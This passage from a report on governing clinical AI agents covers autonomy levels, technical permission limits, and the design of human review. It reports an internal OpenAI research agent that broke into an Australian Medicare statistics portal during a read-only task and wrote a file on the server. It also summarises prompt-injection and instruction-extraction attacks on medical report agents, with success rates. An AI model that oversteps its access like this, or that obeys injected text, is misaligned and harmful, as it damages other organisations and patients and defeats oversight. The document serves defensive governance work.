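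Liu and Liu also want an autonomy safety case, which lists the remaining risks and links the permission to evidence from where the system works, so results from another hospital are not enough. Suppose the assistant prepares bookings at A2 for four weeks, and clerks check all 1,200 and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.25% (at 95% confidence), or three every four weeks. The clinical manager might accept that rate for routine check-ups but not for blood tests that guide the dose of a blood thinner.

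A hospital should reduce an AI system's permissions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes reducing an agent's authority when the capacity to correct its errors declines. For example, if no clerk works on Sunday night, an AI booking assistant could hold its bookings for approval on Monday.

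### A research task that led to a break-in

A written scope of practice does not by itself restrict the software. In June 2026, OpenAI's research team had an AI agent look into public spending on medicine. This was nominally an A0 task, because the agent only had to gather information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files.

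The Medicare portal was a government statistics website, not a hospital system, and held non-sensitive information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency before entering the Medicare portal.

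OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or login details, or had deleted anything. On 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of access to personal information, though investigations were continuing.

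The notice took 83 days to arrive. OpenAI said it learned of the breach in August, while reviewing "misaligned model activity", and its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address for security tips from the public. Staff there first looked at the email about 35 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

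Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had notified the organisations and was providing technical information to support their investigations. Albanese ordered an urgent review and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

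The agent's task required only reading, but it was able to create a file on someone else's server. A hospital agent that looks up treatment guidelines should therefore be able to connect only to approved sites, even if its task seems harmless. Otherwise the hospital, like OpenAI, might have to explain to another organisation what its agent did on that organisation's server.

### Turning a level into technical limits

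The hospital and its supplier can enforce the chosen levels with six kinds of limit.

Each AI agent needs its own account, so that IT security can tell its actions from a doctor's and block the agent without locking the doctor out.

**Least privilege** means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. The discharge assistant needs only the records of patients who are about to go home. The record system could give it access to a patient's record when the doctor marks the patient as ready to leave, and remove that access once the doctor has signed off.

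**Short-lived credentials.** A credential is a password or digital key that a program presents to get access. If the assistant's key expires after 15 minutes, a thief who finds it the next day cannot use it. The key should also stay out of the text that the model reads, because an attacker may be able to extract that text. In an experiment on ten models cited by Goh and colleagues, attempts to extract hidden instructions succeeded 17.7% of the time on average, and a conversational attack raised that rate to 86.2%.

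**Read and write rights should be separate.** The assistant may need to read the whole medication list, but it can write its proposals to a separate draft area. Only a doctor, using their own login, should be able to move a change from there to the list.

**Rate and spending limits.** The invented hospital discharges about 43 patients a day, so a limit of 100 bookings a day would leave room for busy days and stop a runaway agent. A spending limit would cap suppliers' charges in the same way. Goh and colleagues suggest limiting requests by internet address, but many computers in a hospital may share one, so a limit for each account would be more precise. Someone on duty must be able to raise the limit, for instance when the hospital has to empty beds after a major accident.

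An approval gate, built as ordinary software outside the model, should compare each action the model requests with a list of permitted actions and check for any approval the action needs. If a forged letter leads the model to write that the doctor has approved a new dose, the gate should ignore that statement and look for the doctor's authorisation in the record system.

### Four layers between a request and an action

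Goh and colleagues combine several of these limits in a workflow with four layers. When the ward doctor asks the assistant to prepare the heart patient's discharge, the request would pass through them as follows:

1. **Access control.** The system verifies the doctor's identity and checks how many requests she has made.
2. **Input validation.** Software screens the request, and the notes and letters that go with it, for known signs of an attack.
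3. **Output governance.** If the model asks to use another program, a gate checks that the action is within its permitted scope and blocks it otherwise.
4. **Human review.** A clinician or system administrator approves or rejects any high-impact action, such as changing a record or making a referral.

A final filter then checks approved actions and ordinary text for harmful content and sensitive information. In Goh and colleagues' example, a discharge assistant may draft instructions and prepare medication changes, but a clinician must approve any update to the medication list and any follow-up referral.

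The clinical governance committee defines what the model may do, and developers build the filters. IT security manages the accounts and logs, including a log of every blocked request. Clinicians approve the actions that affect individual patients.

Having several independent layers is meant to keep the system safe if one fails. But a persuasive false letter could pass three of them, because the request comes from a real doctor, the letter contains no known attack pattern, and preparing a medication change is a permitted action. The doctor's review would then be the only protection left, and she may not notice the error. The workflow is better suited to stopping an assistant that tries to do something outside its job. Goh and colleagues say the workflow still needs validation in real health care settings.

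### How much restricted access helps

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, used invented patient records to test similar limits on a working application that writes medical reports. In the original design, a single agent had access to every tool and all the data. The application also built the model's input from data held on the user's side, where any logged-in user could alter it. All users shared one conversation, so an attack in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report.

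The redesign divided the work among four agents. The first chose which agents and tools to use and did not see patient data. The second fetched the patient's details, the third compared chest X-rays for signs of Covid-19, and the fourth wrote the report. Each agent started fresh for every request. The server assembled the input, and a policy file listed the tools each agent could use. Other software screened requests for attacks and checked the agents' tool use afterwards.

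Kearns ran both designs with five small commercial models, producing 800 reports without attacks and making 500 attacks. An attack counted as successful if it moved the output away from the correct, attack-free result in the direction the attacker wanted. Altering the data on the user's side worked in 59% of attempts against the original design, and the redesign removed that route. The table shows the other 200 attacks, which Kearns made against both designs.

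| Aim of the attack | Successes, original design | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Make an agent misuse a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report with other text | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Change the diagnosis through notes on similar X-rays | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Change the diagnosis through text in the patient's record | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

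The redesign stopped most of the attacks that needed access the agents no longer had. None of the three remaining disclosures included a patient's record. In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign stopped, the model still made the forbidden request, but the policy file blocked it. This is good evidence for enforcing permissions outside the model.

The redesign gave almost no protection against attacks that changed the diagnosis by putting false text in the patient's record. The agent that writes the report has to read that text and state a diagnosis, so the attacker needs no extra access. Text that imitated a doctor's note was especially effective. Tight permissions could therefore keep an attacker out of other patients' records and still allow a wrong dose into the discharge assistant's draft for this patient.

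Kearns proposes having ordinary software, rather than the model, write important values into a report. After the model had finished, the software would insert the results of trusted tools and flag any sentence that contradicted them. Kearns did not test this, but a hospital could apply the same idea by copying doses into the take-home instructions directly from the medication list the doctor signed.

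With better security, the AI used the right tools, filled in every required field, invented no content and reported any Covid-19 results correctly in 86.5% of reports, up from 72.5%. The typical report took 5 to 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and type of report. It cost at most 20% more for four of the five models.

A hospital with a more secure product might gain less from the redesign, because the original design was unusually exposed. Kearns ran each attack once per model and design, was the only person to score the results, and did not adapt the attacks to the new defences. The study tested the controls together, and Kearns could link at most 12 of the 43 attacks that failed only against the redesign to a particular control.

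### Levels and permissions for the discharge assistant

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends limiting an agent according to how serious an action is and whether staff can reverse it. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* similarly sorts actions into those that may run automatically, those that a clinician must confirm and those that the agent must escalate. On these principles, the invented hospital might set the following limits:

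| Action | Level | Permissions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect results and notes for the doctor | A0 | Read only, for patients being discharged | The doctor needs the information, but wider access would expose more patients |
| Suggest changes to insulin or blood thinners | A1 | Show text on the screen; no prepared order | A wrong dose can kill, so the doctor enters it herself |
| Suggest who should get a follow-up call | A1 | Show a list to the nurse | Nobody may notice that a patient is missing from the list |
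| Prepare other medication changes | A2 | Write to the draft area only | Typing each change takes time, and the doctor can compare the draft with the current list |
| Draft take-home instructions | A2 | Write to the draft area; no right to send or print | The patient will follow them without a nurse nearby |
| Move or cancel an existing visit | A2 | Propose the change to a clerk | The visit may matter to another department |
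| Book a routine visit that the doctor has ordered | A3 | New bookings in listed clinics, within the doctor's dates; two per patient | Staff can move a wrong booking, and the doctor has already made the clinical decision |
| Change its own booking rules | None | No access to settings | The manager could no longer say what the assistant may do |

The hospital already lets the assistant book visits without a signature, but the limits in the table narrow that permission. Goh and colleagues want a clinician to approve follow-up referrals, and under these limits the doctor still decides whether the patient needs a visit, at which clinic and by when, while the assistant only finds the slot. If the doctor has not set a date range, or no slot is free within it, the assistant must pass the case to a clerk.

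A wrong booking can still do harm, for instance if a patient with worsening heart failure waits three weeks too long. The manager could therefore keep bookings for urgent visits and dose-guiding blood tests at A2. A small hospital with 15 discharges a week might keep every booking at A2, because the clerk would need only about half an hour a week to approve them.

### The case for delegating more

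Delegation saves staff time. If a clerk took two minutes to approve each booking, 300 discharges a week would need ten hours of work. The argument for delegation is stronger where there are too few clinicians. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic noted that all but five of the state's counties had a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. It also argued that doctors often renew long-term prescriptions by asking a standard set of questions, or without any contact with the patient. The proposal is included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

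Software can also work at night and ask the same questions every time. Doctronic's process covers eight checks, including side effects, allergies and interactions with other drugs. A hurried doctor might skip some of them. But a mistake in the software's rules affects every patient they apply to.

A hospital can let AI act alone for a defined group of patients and use it to support clinicians with the rest, as *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes. Staff may welcome AI acting alone on routine coordination. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a nurse expected automatic coordination to take a lot of organisational work off the team, but still wanted to know what the system had done.

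### Where AI already acts at A3

Some administrative tools already appear to work at A3. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a handbook for hospital leaders, describes agents that submit requests to insurers without anyone triggering them, and inbox tools that in some set-ups send replies to patients. Clinical examples are harder to find. In June 2026, *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* described current systems as still substantially under human supervision.

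Utah's prescription pilot is the most prominent attempt to go further. The state announced it in January 2026 as an evaluation of autonomous AI, and officials waived laws that do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But the pilot began at A2. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a doctor approves every renewal in the first phase before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second phase, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it, and in the third, doctors check a random sample. The last two phases would be A3.

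The agreement sets limits that would fit well in a scope-of-practice record. The AI can issue renewals for only 30, 60 or 90 days and cannot change a treatment plan. It must pass complex or conflicting cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can always ask for a doctor. Doctronic must report each month how often its AI and the doctors agreed. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

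In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, partly because they feared the AI would authorise renewals without enough clinical oversight. The state refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every decision. This reasonably defended the first phase, but did not settle whether the AI should later act without prior approval.

The early results do not answer that question either. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and classed the reported disagreements between the AI and clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. These results came from the phase in which doctors approved every renewal, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

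Utah has nevertheless expanded the experiment. The state has approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### The case for stopping at A1 or A2

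Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. Breast screening at Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm shows that a hospital can benefit from AI without letting it make the decision. Two radiologists used to read each mammogram, and AI has replaced one of them. In an earlier trial there, one radiologist with AI found more cancers than two radiologists and recalled fewer healthy women. The AI reads the images independently, but a radiologist still reads every one, and the radiologists discuss flagged cases before deciding whom to recall.

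Staff worried that even under this arrangement, the remaining radiologist might miss symptoms that a patient had mentioned to the radiographer, or feel more pressure as the only person who could catch the AI's mistakes. Junior radiologists might also get too little practice, and the threshold for flagging an image could be wrong, which would lead to missed cancers or needless follow-up. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* drew these concerns from sessions with ten hospital employees and interviews with two outside experts. The researchers collected 87 risks, reduced them to 23 by merging duplicates and removing less relevant ones, and agreed on 51 actions to address them.

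The hospital could address many of these risks without giving up the AI. For example, radiographers can mark symptomatic cases so that they go to a special list, and junior radiologists can do practice readings. The 23 risks show how much work a hospital may have to do when it removes one person from a process, even if another remains. They are not evidence that the system is dangerous, because the study did not measure how often they led to harm.

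Removing the last person would require stronger evidence, particularly for medication. Kearns found that false text in a patient's record could still change the diagnosis after a thorough redesign. A doctor might catch such an error at A2, but at A3 it would reach the patient. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of published studies, also found no evaluation of accountability or redress after an AI-related error.

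Under A2, a doctor's signature does not prove that she had the time or information to judge the draft. Utah's draft law would not count a review by a clinician who had too many outputs to review, too little time or too little information. If a hospital cannot give doctors enough time to check the assistant's medication changes, it would be safer to move those changes down to A1, where the doctor has to enter each one herself, than to move them to A3 because the approvals add so little.

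## Making human review catch errors

Having a doctor sign the discharge assistant's drafts protects patients only if she can spot and refuse a bad one. She needs time, information, enough skill to see that a dose is wrong for this patient, the authority to refuse the draft, and a workload light enough to let her use that authority on a busy morning.

### How many errors get past a signature

The invented hospital can estimate how much protection review provides. The starting assumptions are that 2% of the assistant's 300 weekly drafts are seriously wrong, that doctors catch 60% of those, and that checking a draft takes three minutes. The hospital should replace each assumption with its own measurement as soon as it has one.

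On these assumptions, six of the 300 drafts each week (2%) are seriously wrong. Doctors catch 3.6 of them on average, and the other 2.4 reach patients, or about 125 a year. Checking takes doctors 15 hours a week, or a little over four hours for each serious error they catch. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Serious errors reaching patients each week | Doctors' hours each week |
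|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 15 |
| Doctors catch 30% | 4.2 | 15 |
| Doctors catch 80% | 1.2 | 15 |
| Only 1% of drafts are seriously wrong | 1.2 | 15 |
| Checking takes 4.5 minutes | 2.4 | 22.5 |

*For the record*, a review of AI tools that turn speech into clinical notes, reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The last row uses that figure. Halving the number of bad drafts protects patients as much as raising the catch rate from 60% to 80%, and takes no extra time on the ward. A manager who can get the supplier to fix a common fault should do that before asking doctors to read more carefully.

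Reading carefully is also hard when errors are rare. If 20 doctors share the drafts, each reads about 50 every three weeks, and about one of those is seriously wrong.

Even the 2% depends on how errors are counted. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. AI models searched 565 notes for possible errors, two other models tried to refute each one, and 618 errors remained. When the researchers changed only the instructions to the reviewing model, the share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A supplier and a hospital could therefore audit the same notes and honestly report very different error rates, so the hospital should ask how the supplier defined an error and who or what did the checking.

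### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the size of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, and each image came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

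When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong, although they could see the whole image. The suggestions came from the researchers rather than a real product, and nearly a third of the last 40 were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. It is hard to know which way that biases the result, though frequent errors might have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work.

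Written advice can mislead doctors too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into some of the other group's suggestions, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of participants consulted the AI. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI beforehand, which should worry any hospital that relies on training as its main defence. However, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented some of the harm.

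Doctors may also be unable to tell when the AI has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a teaching exercise in which a chatbot improved the accuracy of 185 second-year medical students, but the students could not reliably tell when its influence was helpful and when it was harmful. Ward doctors have much more training than these students, but a manager should still be wary of a staff survey in which everyone says they check the AI's work and would notice a mistake.

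### What doctors do with drafts

Evidence from real use is more mixed than evidence from the experiments, since doctors do not sign everything AI gives them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and also reports low use. It found that clinicians nearly always edited a draft before sending it.

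Clinicians also seem to choose the better drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports 0.27 errors per draft among those that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they did not. The used drafts had about 60% fewer errors, but this does not support the 60% catch rate assumed above, because it reflects which drafts clinicians picked rather than which errors they corrected. A doctor can ignore a poor reply and write two lines of her own more easily than she can ignore a discharge summary that the patient needs before going home.

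Drafts that clinicians used had relatively more errors of subtle clinical reasoning, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care or to explain which symptoms should prompt them to return. Nothing on the page looks wrong when such advice is missing, so to notice the omission, the doctor has to stop reading and think about what the draft should have contained.

*For the record* reports a much more encouraging result for notes made by speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This may be because speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in the sentence, which a reader easily notices. A language model's mistakes are usually fluent, so the discharge assistant's reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them.

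How doctors correct AI drafts also matters. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly, and changed others by telling the AI what to fix. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. A study of nine doctors is weak evidence, but it suggests that a doctor who tells the discharge assistant to "make the warning clearer" should reread the whole draft, including the parts she had already checked.

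All this checking can use up the time that the AI was meant to save. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real conversations between patients and their doctors. AI-drafted replies were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. They often created more editing work than they saved. In New York, the AI drafted replies to every message, although 80% never got a response. A hospital can save reviewers some of this work by generating drafts only on request.

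### Ignoring correct advice

People who see too many false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones, a problem called alert fatigue. It is the opposite of automation bias, and a hospital can easily cause one while trying to reduce the other. To catch missed errors, a hospital can add a second program that warns the doctor about suspicious drafts, but whether this helps depends mostly on how rare the errors are.

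*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* tested a language model on 800 consecutive reports from an emergency department. The model found 117 real errors, most often omissions. Only 56.5% of its flags were correct, which implies that about 90 of roughly 207 flags were false. Radiologists might well accept that many false flags, since each takes little time to dismiss and checking with AI was faster than proofreading without it.

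Suppose the same checker raised false flags at the same rate on the discharge assistant's drafts. It would produce about 34 false flags a week (90 in 800, applied to 300 drafts). At most six flags could point to seriously wrong drafts, so even if the checker caught every one, only about 15% of its flags would be right. The share would be this low because serious errors are much rarer among the assistant's drafts than in the radiology study. After a month of these false flags, many doctors would dismiss the warnings, including the one about the blood thinner.

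The number of alerts can also rise without anyone intending it, as the Epic Sepsis Model's did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A manager should therefore limit alerts per doctor per shift and have someone review the alert threshold when the system exceeds that limit. Raising the threshold will make the checker miss more errors, but its warnings don't catch any errors if nobody reads them.

### When refusing the AI is costly

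In the trials with ChatGPT, each doctor could decide whether to consult it, and no patient was waiting for a bed. Doctors on a ward are under more pressure. Suppose a doctor has twelve discharges to finish by noon, and checking the AI's draft instructions takes three minutes for each patient, or 36 minutes in total. If rejecting a draft means spending another 12 minutes writing the instructions herself, three rejections double her work to 72 minutes. If the hospital also judges her ward by how many patients leave before noon, she has a strong reason to sign a draft even when she isn't sure it is correct.

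The nurse who goes through the discharge instructions with the patient is often the last person who could notice an error. By then a doctor has signed them. The nurse needs the right to delay the discharge, and a doctor who will answer the phone without treating the call as a nuisance. A written policy that "any member of staff may override the AI" does little to help a junior nurse who has seen a colleague told off for keeping a patient in a bed too long.

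Staffing software creates the same problem less visibly. If it predicts that a ward needs four nurses tonight and the nurse in charge thinks it needs five, she can overrule it only if the budget covers a fifth. Many rules also make disagreeing harder than agreeing, for example by requiring a written reason only when she departs from the prediction. Each departure then puts her name on record, while a bad night with four nurses looks like the software's mistake.

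The interviews in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* showed that staff want to be able to intervene, but not how often nurses and doctors can overrule the software they have now. A hospital would do better to measure this itself, by comparing how often staff refuse drafts on quiet days and on busy ones. If doctors refuse 5% of drafts on a quiet Sunday and 1% on a crowded Monday, they probably lacked the time to refuse more on Monday, since the drafts are unlikely to have improved that much in a day.

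Some changes are easy to make. Refusing a draft can take the same number of clicks as accepting it, with an optional box for the reason. The hospital can exclude discharges with a refused draft from its noon target. It can also tell the nurse in charge, in writing, how many extra staff she may call in without approval. None of this will work if managers treat a high refusal rate as a sign of difficult staff, because staff will soon start accepting drafts they should refuse.

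### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

Reviewers can catch errors only if they could have done the task themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs that routine AI use might weaken this ability. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. At four centres in Poland, the AI switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

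In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

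The study was observational, though, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, in January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues could not check whether doctors were rushing because they had no data on how long each one spent inspecting the bowel. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as would be expected if their high rates that quarter were partly luck.

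Another result from the same study suggests that lost skill doesn't fully explain the fall in detection. On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI, although that difference could be chance. Trials have generally found that AI raises detection. If it did here, either the doctors had lost more skill in a few months than the AI could make up for, or the patients and the pace of work had changed. The second explanation seems more likely to account for at least part of the fall.

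A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a convenient substitute for counting adenomas.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
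|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. The trial is larger and better designed than the Polish study, but it does not rule out a moderate effect. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase, and all of them had over a year of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

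Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss might then be a temporary lapse of attention that ends when doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a hospital that has to work without AI during a long outage, but less so for everyday review, because the doctors who check the discharge assistant's drafts use the assistant every day.

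Training with AI may help doctors perform better without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better without it than conventionally trained doctors. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

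Hospital leaders disagree about how much the loss of clinical skills matters. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Eric Poon of Duke Health asks which skills clinicians need to retain, given that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at MetroHealth, recalls worrying that young surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they rarely need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of the complications. His example suggests that not every old skill needs preserving, but those surgeons can still tell when an operation is going badly. Doctors who sign discharge plans likewise need to still be able to tell whether a plan is sensible, because their signature is supposed to show that they have judged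 it.

### When doctors make the result worse

Better checking is only worthwhile if the reviewer improves the AI's draft, and sometimes the AI does better alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), giving physicians a language model to help with diagnostic cases did not significantly improve their scores, and the model alone scored significantly higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians often failed to get or use the model's better answers, perhaps because few knew how to ask for them.

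Models have improved greatly since then. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists comparisons in which AI outperformed physicians at diagnosis, choice of tests and treatment recommendations. If that becomes normal on the ward, a doctor who overrules the AI will usually be wrong.

A better design can close much of the gap. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built a version of GPT-4 that wrote its own assessment of a case, compared it with the clinician's and listed where the two agreed and disagreed. Of the 70 clinicians who took part, 27 saw the AI's assessment first, while the other 43 gave their own answers first and then revised them.

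Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% beforehand and 82% afterward. The AI alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on the measure, which was not significantly different from the clinicians working with it. Doctors with the AI therefore did better than unaided doctors, but the trial offers no evidence that adding a doctor improved on the AI alone. In the second group, the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect care, improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12.

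These are written cases, with the relevant facts already gathered and no forged letters. On a ward, a doctor may know things the record omits, such as that the patient cannot read or that her daughter manages her tablets. Everett and colleagues also did not insert errors into the AI's advice, so their trial measures how well doctors use good advice rather than how well they resist bad advice. A hospital needs both abilities, but strengthening one can weaken the other.

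Under the earlier assumptions, doctors reviewing the discharge assistant's drafts catch 3.6 serious errors a week. If they also introduce a serious error into 3.6 of the 294 good drafts, or 1.2%, review adds as many serious errors as it removes and still takes 15 hours. The hospital should have someone examine a sample of doctors' changes and count the harmful ones, because otherwise it cannot know whether requiring a doctor's signature makes patients safer.

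### Changing how the review works

The most common suggestion is to have the doctor decide before she sees the AI's answer, so that she cannot simply adopt it. Everett and colleagues' results offer little support for this when the AI is good. Scores did not differ significantly overall between clinicians who saw the AI's answer first and those who decided first, and those who saw it first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But Dratsch's study shows that radiologists who see the AI's suggestion as they read can be misled when it is wrong. As a compromise, a doctor using the discharge assistant could note the medication changes, the follow-up and the main warning sign before opening the draft. At half a minute per patient, this would take 2.5 hours a week, and it would direct her attention to omissions, which are the hardest errors to see.

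Showing the source passages for an AI draft lets the doctor check it without searching the record. If the draft gives a dose, for example, a click could show the line in the medication list it came from. This works well for catching facts that the AI misread or invented, but it does not reveal what the AI left out, so the screen should also list recent results and letters that the draft did not use. A link to a forged clinic letter could make a false claim more convincing, so the screen should state where each document came from and whether anyone at the hospital has confirmed it.

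The software can also flag advice that may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had some training in AI. They assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each piece of advice, this group saw a rating averaged from three different language models and a traffic light based on that rating. The group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

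The traffic light is cheap and is one of the few remedies supported by a randomised trial. However, a green light on a wrong answer could make doctors less careful than no light at all. Three models that read the same false letter may all accept it, as most of the agents in Sakib and colleagues' experiments did. The hospital should test the traffic light with tampered records before relying on it.

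To measure the hospital's catch rate instead of assuming 60%, the clinical manager can plant a known error in a few drafts and count how many the doctors correct. Software must stop every planted draft before it reaches a patient or the record, and the doctor should learn what the error was straight after the review. Staff should know about the programme, because secret tests would make doctors distrust both the manager and the drafts, but they should not know which drafts contain planted errors. The errors should include missing warnings and missing follow-up as well as wrong doses.

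If the hospital plants five errors a week, it will have planted 20 after four weeks. If doctors catch 12 of them, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. That estimate is precise enough to compare one year with the next, but not to judge individual doctors, and a manager who used it to judge them would lose their cooperation.

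A doctor who changes nothing in an AI-written note may have read an excellent draft or may not have read it at all, so the share of text that doctors edit is an unreliable measure of review. Many hospitals will still be tempted to use it because it covers every note without extra work for staff. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe, and the supplier reported how much of the content they changed. The pilot sensibly added a survey in which physicians rated 356 of the notes for omissions, invented content and other errors, and scored the possible harm of each.

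A second review is worth the time for dangerous cases. Suppose that 40 of the 300 weekly discharges involve insulin or a blood thinner, and that half of the six serious errors occur among them. Doctors, who catch 60% of errors, would miss an average of 1.2 of those three. If a pharmacist then spends three minutes on each of the 40 drafts and catches 60% of the remaining errors, about 0.5 are left, and the total that reaches patients falls from 2.4 to 1.7 a week. This takes two hours. Giving all 300 drafts a second review would reduce the total to about 1.0, but would take 15 hours.

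These figures assume that the pharmacist and the doctor miss different errors, but they will often miss the same ones, particularly if the pharmacist sees that a doctor has already approved the draft. The same applies when the second reviewer is an AI. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The AI had probably copied the clinician's diagnoses. A second reviewer, human or AI, should judge the risky items before learning what the first one decided.

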